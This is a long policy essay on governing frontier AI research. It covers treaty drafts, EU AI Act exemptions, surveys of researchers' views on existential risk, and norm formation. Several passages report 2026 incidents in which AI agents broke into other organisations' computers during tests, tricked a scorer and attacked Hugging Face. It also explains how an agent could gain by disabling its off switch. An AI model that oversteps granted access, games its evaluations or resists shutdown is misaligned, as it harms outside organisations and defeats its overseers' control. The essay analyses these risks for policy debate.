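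The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that banning more capable AI would deprive patients of new treatments. The objection is fair for general-purpose models that help with biology, but not for narrow ones like the tumour detector. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and sees a case for a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who back the bill.

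Traits have an important advantage over computation because they describe what people are worried about. But developers usually learn a model's traits by testing it after training, when the dangerous system already exists. If the law punished only people who knew about a trait, companies would have a reason not to look for it. The recklessness standard that Reason criticises helps because it may cover a company that deliberately avoids testing.

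The ban on automating research also covers how people run models, which MIRI's limits mostly leave out. The treaty draft lets people keep running existing models on the grounds that, in August 2025, these didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. The draft acknowledges that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Reason reports a November 2026 estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. By the draft's own reasoning, limits on training alone may no longer be enough.

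### Exempting research by purpose and stage

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates products. As adopted in 2024, it has two research exemptions, one based on a system's purpose and the other on its stage of development. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The second exemption is broader in that it also covers a company preparing a commercial product. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and researchers still have to obey other laws.

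Both imaginary projects benefit. The student's experiments are research on models that nobody plans to sell, and the Act doesn't restrict publishing the method. The hospitals can train a model of any size, because the Act's presumption that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk covers only general-purpose models, and a tumour detector isn't one. The Act starts to regulate the hospitals' model when they try it on patients or put it into ordinary use. That timing is sensible for a medical model, since it can't hurt a patient before a doctor relies on it.

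It is less sensible for a model that can break into other organisations' computers during a test, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the EU's AI Office asked both companies for information after deciding that their voluntary disclosures weren't enough. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

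The companies have a good argument based on the wording of the Act. The break-ins happened during testing, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's unreleased prototype fits that description closely.

The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. Regulators could argue that the agents were tested this way because they acted on real servers. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since an agent that escapes from a laboratory isn't taking part in a planned trial.

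Regulators have a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from the *development* of those models as well as from their sale and use. This duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Article 2(8) also refers to activity before a model goes on the market, so it probably does not cover a company running new tests on a model it already sells. Whether the exemption applies may therefore differ between models in the same incident, and the unreleased prototype would be the hardest for regulators to reach.

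Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. If the companies' reading is right, the Act's strictest rules apply only after one of the most dangerous stages of a frontier model's life cycle. Lawmakers could fix this and keep the exemption for most researchers, for example by withdrawing it when an experiment gives a highly capable model tools and reduced safeguards.

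### Lists of dangerous experiments in biology

Biologists have more experience with listing specific experiments to restrict or review. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scher and colleagues note that the guidelines prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they start, including making a vaccine ineffective and making a pathogen spread more easily. A 2012 US policy for government-funded research combined a similar list of seven effects with a list of 15 pathogens and toxins.

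A project needed review only if it involved a listed agent and researchers could reasonably expect a listed effect. Requiring both kept the rule narrow. Changing how easily a harmless yeast spreads didn't require review, and neither did ordinary work on a listed virus.

An AI version might list effects such as making general-purpose training several times cheaper, or removing a model's ability to refuse. A replacement for the list of pathogens is harder to find. A list of named models would be out of date within months, so regulators would have to use computation or measured capability instead, with the problems those bring. A list of models would also fail to cover the student's method, because it works on any model and the experiments involve only tiny ones.

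Lawmakers can still borrow the idea that being on a list triggers a review rather than an automatic ban. That would suit the student's project, whose danger depends on how well the method works and who gets it. It would not apply to the medical model and, like the topic rule, would miss unexpected discoveries.

### Academic freedom

MIRI's chip limit would not affect most university laboratories, but its restrictions on research topics would. Countries would have to stop people from teaching or publishing banned research, including work done on a laptop. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea", but defend this one as necessary because capability depends on both computation and algorithms. They argue that if only computation were limited, people could compensate with better algorithms. They hope the restrictions would do negligible damage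 outside AI, but accept that they may have to be somewhat broad within it.

The reasoning is sound if governments need to stop capability from advancing for decades, but it seems doubtful that the restrictions could stay narrow. Ten papers that each cut the computation needed by a tenth would together cut it almost threefold, which is a year of average progress. Much of the yearly trend could therefore continue if regulators banned only large improvements, but banning small ones too would close down a good part of ordinary machine learning research.

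The drafters point out that governments have restricted knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Until 1996, the United States controlled the export of much cryptography as weaponry. These examples show that such rules are possible, but not that they are lawful or wise. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the secrecy rule violated free speech, and that question is still unresolved.

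### Surveillance

Critics can also object that a government able to track chips, inspect training runs and question scientists could use those powers against its opponents. The draft would give the Chinese government a role in interviewing researchers, and it relies partly on states to protect whistleblowers who might inform on those same states.

Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse these measures, but argue that doing nothing is more dangerous because an obedient superintelligence might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, possibly as few as one to ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries and transparency. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear facilities.

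The strength of this argument depends on how likely superintelligence seems without a treaty. Someone who expects it within a few years may reasonably accept inspectors in data centres to prevent it, but someone who thinks it is far off would be accepting new police powers now to guard against a remote danger. Pointing to existing surveillance is unlikely to persuade many opponents of the new powers, since many of them object to the existing ones too.

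Meeting either of the two objections also makes the other harder to meet. If governments leave research free, algorithms will keep improving, and the computation limits will work only if inspectors monitor smaller and smaller computers. Restricting research lets governments leave home computers alone but requires them to watch scientists. The drafters chose to restrict research, which affects thousands of specialists instead of nearly everyone with a computer.

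They suggest that countries begin with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also expect social disapproval of dangerous AI research to help a great deal. The draft depends on that disapproval more than its legal language suggests, because nobody can inspect what a student tries on eight chips. The student's colleagues are the people most likely to report it, and they will do so only if they think the research is wrong.

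## Which risk arguments researchers accept and which they reject

Researchers are unlikely to object to a colleague's work unless they think it adds to a real danger. Most accept that AI can spread false information and help criminals. They disagree far more about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity.

The main argument for existential risk has four premises:

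1. People will build AI systems that are more capable than humans at almost everything.
2. Developers will find it hard to give these systems the goals they intend, and hard to check whether they have succeeded.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more power and less interference, so a system with the wrong goal will tend to gain power and avoid correction.
4. Competition will push companies and governments to use such systems anyway.

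A researcher can think each premise is probably true and still doubt the conclusion. If they give each of the four premises a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. At 80% each, the chance is 41%. The calculation leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse, and the chance that people would recover from a loss of control.

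### Whether very capable systems are coming

Many researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far off to worry about. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning about nine statements based on objections that researchers had raised in interviews. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing machine learning methods could produce it.

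People who take the risk seriously reply that a distant danger still deserves work if the solution could take decades, and that researchers have been poor at judging how distant it is. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave even odds by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 a year later. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems, yet the attacks on encryption schemes that Claude found in 2026 were already publishable mathematics.

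In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Some signatories run research at these companies, so their view deserves weight, but their employers also benefit when investors believe that automation could be close.

If AI takes over AI research, capability could grow too quickly for anybody to find and fix faults. Fortune (2026) describes researchers' worry about this happening alongside misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that differ from what developers intended. Many researchers apparently find the argument for such a feedback loop plausible without expecting a sudden jump in capability. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, but gave only a 10% chance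 that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of being able to do every task better than them.

### Whether goals are hard to set and check

The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...". Of the researchers surveyed in 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. So the premise is fairly popular among researchers, but they doubt that the problem is urgent.

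Those who reject it often answer that AI has no goals that could be wrong. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Gowers recalls relying on a similar argument in January 2025, that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants.

The reply is that the argument doesn't require AI systems to want things the way people do. A chess program doesn't long to win, but it picks moves that make winning more likely, and an opponent who ignores this will lose. The argument applies to any system that chooses its actions by their results, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

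Language models learn from human writing, so they probably understand what people want much better than older kinds of AI would have. This is a better objection, but a system can understand what people want without acting on it, as a good fraudster does. OpenAI's agents, for example, could almost certainly have worked out that the company didn't want them to trick its scorer.

The incidents also showed how hard it is to check whether a model is misaligned. Anthropic changed its mind even though it had full records of its own incidents. Researchers had expected this kind of difficulty. In 2023, 61% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know an AI system's true reasons for a choice.

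But sceptics can cite the same records. Break-ins were very rare in Anthropic's test runs, so the usual training methods produced acceptable behaviour nearly all the time, at least in this respect. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much harm one bad run could do.

### Whether many goals reward gaining power or avoiding correction

Safety researchers call this premise instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent has to finish a long calculation, with a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 80% of the time. If it disables the switch, which adds a 1% chance of failing in some other way, it succeeds 99% of the time. The numbers would be the same if the task were designing a drug or booking a holiday. They change only if the agent's goal also penalizes disabling the switch, and developers then have to specify that penalty correctly along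 with everything else.

In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed with the commonsense objection that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The reply is that a sufficiently capable system could copy itself elsewhere or hide its actions until it is too late. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff could have switched the agents off but didn't. Better procedures can fix that for current systems but would do little against a system that nobody could detect or stop.

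Opinion on this premise depends a lot on the wording. Field found that 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some of the best AI systems might have in 2043, and the median respondent considered only one of them, taking actions to attain power, less likely than not.

The 2026 incidents are good evidence that models will take access they were not given when it helps with a task. There is much less evidence that models have lasting goals of their own, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a more extreme possibility, in which "self-sovereign" agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks (summarised in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow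 the AI race*, 2026). This is still hypothetical, though the individual steps no longer sound very far-fetched.

### Whether competition will put such systems to use

None of Field's nine statements concerns competition, so the survey doesn't show how many researchers reject this premise. The obvious objection to it is that no sensible company would use a system it couldn't control, because an accident could ruin the company too.

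A company that doesn't wait isn't necessarily reckless. It may honestly judge its own system safe enough and think that waiting would only hand the lead to somebody less careful. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing all frontier AI development. According to Axios, the Trump administration's answer is that the United States can't pause because China won't.

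The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that caution is possible despite competition. But they lasted only weeks and covered only part of each company's work, and a problem with a system's goals could take years to solve.

### What surveys asked and what researchers answered

Zhang and colleagues ran one of the earlier large surveys in 2019. They wrote to 2,652 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 took part. They asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that can do everything better than people. The median respondent gave 20% to "extremely good" and 2% to "extremely bad", which they illustrated with human extinction.

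AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked nearly the same question repeatedly. Its median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778, who came from six publication venues instead of two. In 2023 AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three questions that mentioned extinction more directly:

| What the 2023 question asked about | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
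|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within a hundred years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The answers are close enough to show that the 5% doesn't depend on one particular wording, but they are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet it got the higher median. AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one question or the other, so the most likely explanation is chance or the wording, since naming a cause probably makes an outcome easier to imagine.

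In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A majority (55%) also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers therefore seem to believe both that the public worries for bad reasons and that there is a small chance of disaster.

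Many more researchers support safety research than accept the full argument. The share who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Researchers were more divided in 2023 about the speed of progress. For the next five years, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that opinion has shifted, but different surveys can give different results even when opinion hasn't changed.

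AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and said the results were coming soon, but its 2023 survey appears to be the latest with published results. That survey predates the incidents of 2026 and most of the progress that led to them.

### Criticism of the questions

In 2023, AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take a survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Dietterich declined after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took an existential-risk perspective and that framing questions this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

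O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, make the related criticism that asking scientists for the probability of a catastrophe treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In mid-2024 they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. The largest were malicious use at 10.6%, misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

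This finding doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, though O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about something that is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey too, more respondents (86%) had substantial or extreme concern about false information than about any other scenario. The 3.4% also excludes related categories, such as alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). The three total about 8%, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one. Answers to the open question are good evidence of what researchers have on their minds, but not of how dangerous they think AI is.

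There is better evidence that researchers' numbers are unreliable. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do all *tasks* better than people, and others when machines would be able to do all *occupations*. The answers should be nearly the same, but the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In a separate study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' quantitative training may protect them from some of this. Even so, a researcher who writes "5%" may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

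In a 2022 tournament, 88 "superforecasters", people chosen for their accuracy on other questions, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3%. Superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, so it isn't obvious whose estimate to prefer.

### Criticism of who responds

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part. Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that respondents were paid, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. It calculates that even if the least worried people dropped out or skipped a question about extinction, the median answer would still be 5%.

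That calculation covers only people who started the survey. If the other 85% had all answered 0%, the true median would be zero. Arithmetic can't rule this out, but the best evidence against it is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People who have barely considered a subject have no strong reason to answer a survey to promote it.

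*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys may also be biased the other way, by including too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. People who think AI is likely to be disastrous may also choose another career, in which case even a perfect response rate wouldn't capture their views.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues has the same weakness to a greater degree. They invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 who started the questionnaire. Their analysis uses only 4,260 responses, or 4.3%, and AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%. The lower rate is the better one to compare with AI Impacts' own 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

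### Whether sceptics simply haven't read the arguments

Field wanted to know whether experts reject safety arguments or have never encountered them. He sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. Field asked how well they knew several terms from machine learning and from safety research.

Most of the researchers (63%) had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 21% knew at least a fair amount about it. For scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, the figures were 58% and 23%. The alignment problem was better known, but a third had at most heard of it.

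Field found that people who knew terms such as "scalable oversight" were more worried. Among those familiar with that term, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement.

That may be true, but the evidence is weak. The familiar group had only about two dozen people, so 15% is three or four of them. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. Worried people also invented most of the vocabulary, and a researcher can understand that a machine might resist being switched off without knowing the technical name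 for it.

Comparing groups is more useful for finding the actual disagreement. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before anyone read any arguments:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
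| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ greatly on how soon AGI could arrive and whether people could still turn off a dangerous system, but only slightly on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. So an essay that mainly explains why machines might try to preserve themselves is arguing for something many academics already partly accept.

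This conclusion is tentative. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Many came from an AI safety fellowship in which Field also took part.

In the last two rows, 77% of respondents overall agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But this means that someone's agreement with a mild statement about safety is weak evidence that they accept the stronger argument.

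### The Gates and Burns pilot

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested which introductions to AI safety appeal to machine learning researchers. They recruited 28 people at random from those who had published papers at three leading conferences in 2021. The participants read or watched several pieces and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was.

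Combining the three ratings gave this order:

1. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, about how larger AI systems can behave in qualitatively new ways
2. A talk by Gates about interviews with AI researchers, and an article by Sam Bowman, also a machine learning researcher, roughly level
3. Pieces by John Schulman, a leading developer of reinforcement learning methods, and Stuart Russell, also roughly level
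4. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning
5. Joseph Carlsmith's case that power-seeking AI could be an existential risk

Participants tended to dislike the last two, which many people already concerned about AI risk consider excellent. In written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and for pieces by AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more short technical introductions and more lists of problems that machine learning researchers could start on immediately.

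With 28 participants, the exact order means little, but the general preference for technical material agrees with what others have seen when talking to researchers. The reason is less clear. Most of the better-liked pieces were by people with a reputation in machine learning, so readers may have been responding to the author's name as well as the style. Putting the same names on different texts would test this, but the pilot didn't do that. Participants may also have rated Gates's own talk higher out of politeness, because they knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't yet paid them.

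A more serious problem with using these ratings to choose persuasive texts is that participants didn't say whether they had changed their minds. An article with a lower rating could have changed a researcher's opinion more. A researcher who already thinks large models will sometimes surprise their developers might give an article arguing this 6 out of 7 for agreement and learn nothing new about risk. The same researcher might give 3 to an article arguing that AI could kill everyone, yet go from thinking the chance is one in a thousand to thinking it is one in fifty.

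Critics of the pilot made this objection to the winning series, Steinhardt's posts, which barely mention alignment and never explicitly claim that AI could cause extinction. One critic guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. On this view, researchers disliked the conclusion, not the presentation, and a milder text succeeds by persuading them of a weaker claim.

Gates's talk did well in the pilot even though it was about alignment and existential risk throughout, so researchers will evidently listen to the strong claim in some forms. Others defended mild texts as a first step, since a reader who starts thinking about how models might fail could later reach the stronger conclusion alone. That is possible, but nobody followed the participants long enough to find out. This defense also drew the objection that honesty requires choosing arguments because they are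 true, not because readers are less likely to resist them. Recommending Steinhardt's series meets that standard if its claims are worth making for their own sake, but it is harder to defend if the only purpose is to lead readers to the stronger conclusion.

### How far arguments move people

Field did measure participants' opinions before and after each read one of four randomly assigned texts: a summary of alignment fears by Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts had much the same effect as the news article. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, which again shows that people can approve of an argument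 without changing their opinions much.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. A reading of less than five minutes is also a weak test, since few people would expect it to overturn a view formed over a career.

Longer exchanges haven't been much better at changing the minds of people who already know the subject. In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them look for the sources of their disagreement. Neither side moved substantially towards the other. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

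A public audience was easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled people at a Harvard event where Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and Kestin raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after were matched, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies continue largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

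| How much people had already heard about the argument | Number | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Views changed most among the people who knew least, as one would expect if a single talk contains little that is new to experts. Only ten people described themselves as experts and only two of them changed their answers, which is too little evidence to show that the event made experts more sceptical. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction and began far more worried than AI researchers in general. There was no comparison group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most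 of these limits. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, so an independent repetition with machine learning researchers would be valuable.

Gowers, who had been sceptical, gives a more detailed account of how that opinion shifted. Gowers describes the debate as having layers, starting with the objections that occur to anyone, followed by the standard replies and then replies to those. A three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on a book about extinction from AI, apparently did little to change Gowers's mind, because Gowers was still raising objections from the first layer. The later shift came mostly because Gowers became more willing to consider the subject, after avoiding it partly out of fear that taking it seriously would bring moral obligations. A mathematician friend asked for help with a new safety institute, the more disturbing details of the Hugging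 Face attack came out, and Gowers read the book within a day. Gowers is still very uncertain about the risk but now thinks it deserves serious attention.

One account is weak evidence, but it suggests why short texts have such small effects. People who don't want to think about a danger can stop at the first objection, and they can ignore an essay more easily than a colleague's request.

Events can also make researchers more confident that very capable systems are coming without making them more worried about those systems. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, and respondents brought forward their date for machines that outperform people at every task by 13 years. Their median estimate of the probability of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, and the average fell from 14% to 9%. The 2026 incidents bear more directly on whether people can control such systems, and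 they coincided with stronger warnings from those who already took the risk seriously. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, the RLHF pioneer, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Finding out whether the incidents also persuaded sceptics would require asking a similar group of researchers the 2023 questions again.

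## What a norm is and how machine learning conferences have tried to create them

Whether researchers take a precaution depends partly on what they believe others do and expect, and those beliefs sustain a norm. Persuading researchers that a danger is real therefore doesn't always change how they work. Someone who accepts every argument for checking containment may still skip the check if other teams skip it and nobody would mind.

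### Bicchieri's definition

In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri counts a rule as a social norm in a group if enough members meet two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and which situations it applies to.
2. They prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too.

Some people comply because they think the expectation is legitimate. Others comply only if they also believe that colleagues might reward or punish them, usually through gossip, criticism or exclusion. "Enough" can mean a different number for each person.

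Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist without anyone following it. Suppose 80 of 100 researchers know they ought to check containment and would gladly do so if others did, but nobody checks because each believes the others don't. The group still has a norm by Bicchieri's definition.

Bicchieri reserves the term for situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. For example, two teams may both benefit if neither causes an accident that discredits the field, while each would save a week by skipping its own checks. Adapting Bicchieri's rankings, a team might order the four possible outcomes like this, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

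| Outcome | A team that wants only its own gain | A team that follows the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams check | 2 | 1 |
| Neither team checks | 3 | 2 |
| It skips and the other checks | 1 | 3 |
| It checks and the other skips | 4 | 4 |

The first kind of team skips the check whatever the other team does. The second kind does whatever it expects the other team to do. A norm therefore requires people to trust that others will follow it, but it doesn't require them to be selfless.

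### Habits, written rules and private convictions

We can distinguish a norm from other reasons for doing the same thing by asking what a person would do if their beliefs about others changed.

A researcher who saves a dated copy of their code every evening has a habit, and would keep doing it even if everyone else stopped.

If a researcher would refuse to work on weapons even if every colleague accepted such work and thought refusing was silly, the researcher has a private conviction.

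Written rules have formal penalties. NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers in its evaluations and datasets track from using language models, and for serious violations it may reject the reviewers' own papers without review. In the main track, it is running an experiment with approved AI help, so reviewers have little reason to think that using them is wrong in itself. If reviewers obey the ban only when they might get caught, it has not become a norm.

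Code sharing can be a norm. A researcher may publish code mainly because most colleagues do and would think less of a paper without it. If colleagues stopped sharing code and asking for it, this researcher would stop too.

Organisers can also write a rule that conflicts with what researchers expect of them. While preparing its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS linked to a US government sanctions tool that covered far more restrictions than the conference was legally required to apply. According to NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* (2026), this alarmed many researchers, and the organisers apologised, blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers and corrected the link.

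### Why average opinion does not settle the matter

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out how people's choices add up across a group when each choice depends on what others do. A person's threshold is the number of others who must do something before that person will. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to adopting a safety practice.

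Suppose 100 researchers are deciding whether to publish a containment plan before they test an agent. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must publish first, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one researcher at each. The researcher with a threshold of 0 publishes, which is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 1. Those two plans are enough for the next researcher, and so on until all 100 have published.

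If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first researcher to publish would still do so, but everybody else would be waiting for at least two others, so adoption would stop at one person.

Granovetter expresses the process as:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

Here *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has adopted the practice at step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Adoption stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the second group, one person has a threshold of 0 or lower and nobody else has a threshold of 1 or lower, so adoption stops at one person.

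The average threshold is 49.5 in the first group and 49.51 in the second. A survey would find almost the same opinions in both, but everyone in the first group adopts the practice and only one person in the second does. A group that is more willing on average can end up with even fewer adopters. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everybody has a threshold of 1. Each person would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody goes first, so nobody adopts the practice.

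In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research higher priority, but we can't predict from that figure whether any particular safety practice will spread. We would also need to know how many researchers would adopt the practice alone, and how many would adopt it when only a few others had.

Real groups are probably less fragile than Granovetter's example. Macy and Evtushenko point out that the original model assumes people know their thresholds exactly and never act on impulse. They gave each person a probability of acting instead:

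*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

*T* is the person's threshold and *L* is the current level of adoption, both as percentages of the group. *m* sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With *m* = 0.2, when one researcher in 100 has adopted the practice, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of joining at the next step, and someone with a threshold of 30 has a 0.3% chance. A gap of one or two people is therefore unlikely to stop adoption for long, though a gap of thirty still could. A little randomness can also start adoption in a group where nobody would otherwise go first.

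Macy and Evtushenko note that Granovetter did not test the model on real groups, and nobody can measure a researcher's threshold with a questionnaire. The model's general lesson is still useful, as is Granovetter's point that people respond to the colleagues they can see, not to the whole population. A doctoral student may see ten people in a laboratory and never learn that a practice is common elsewhere.

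### How researchers misjudge one another

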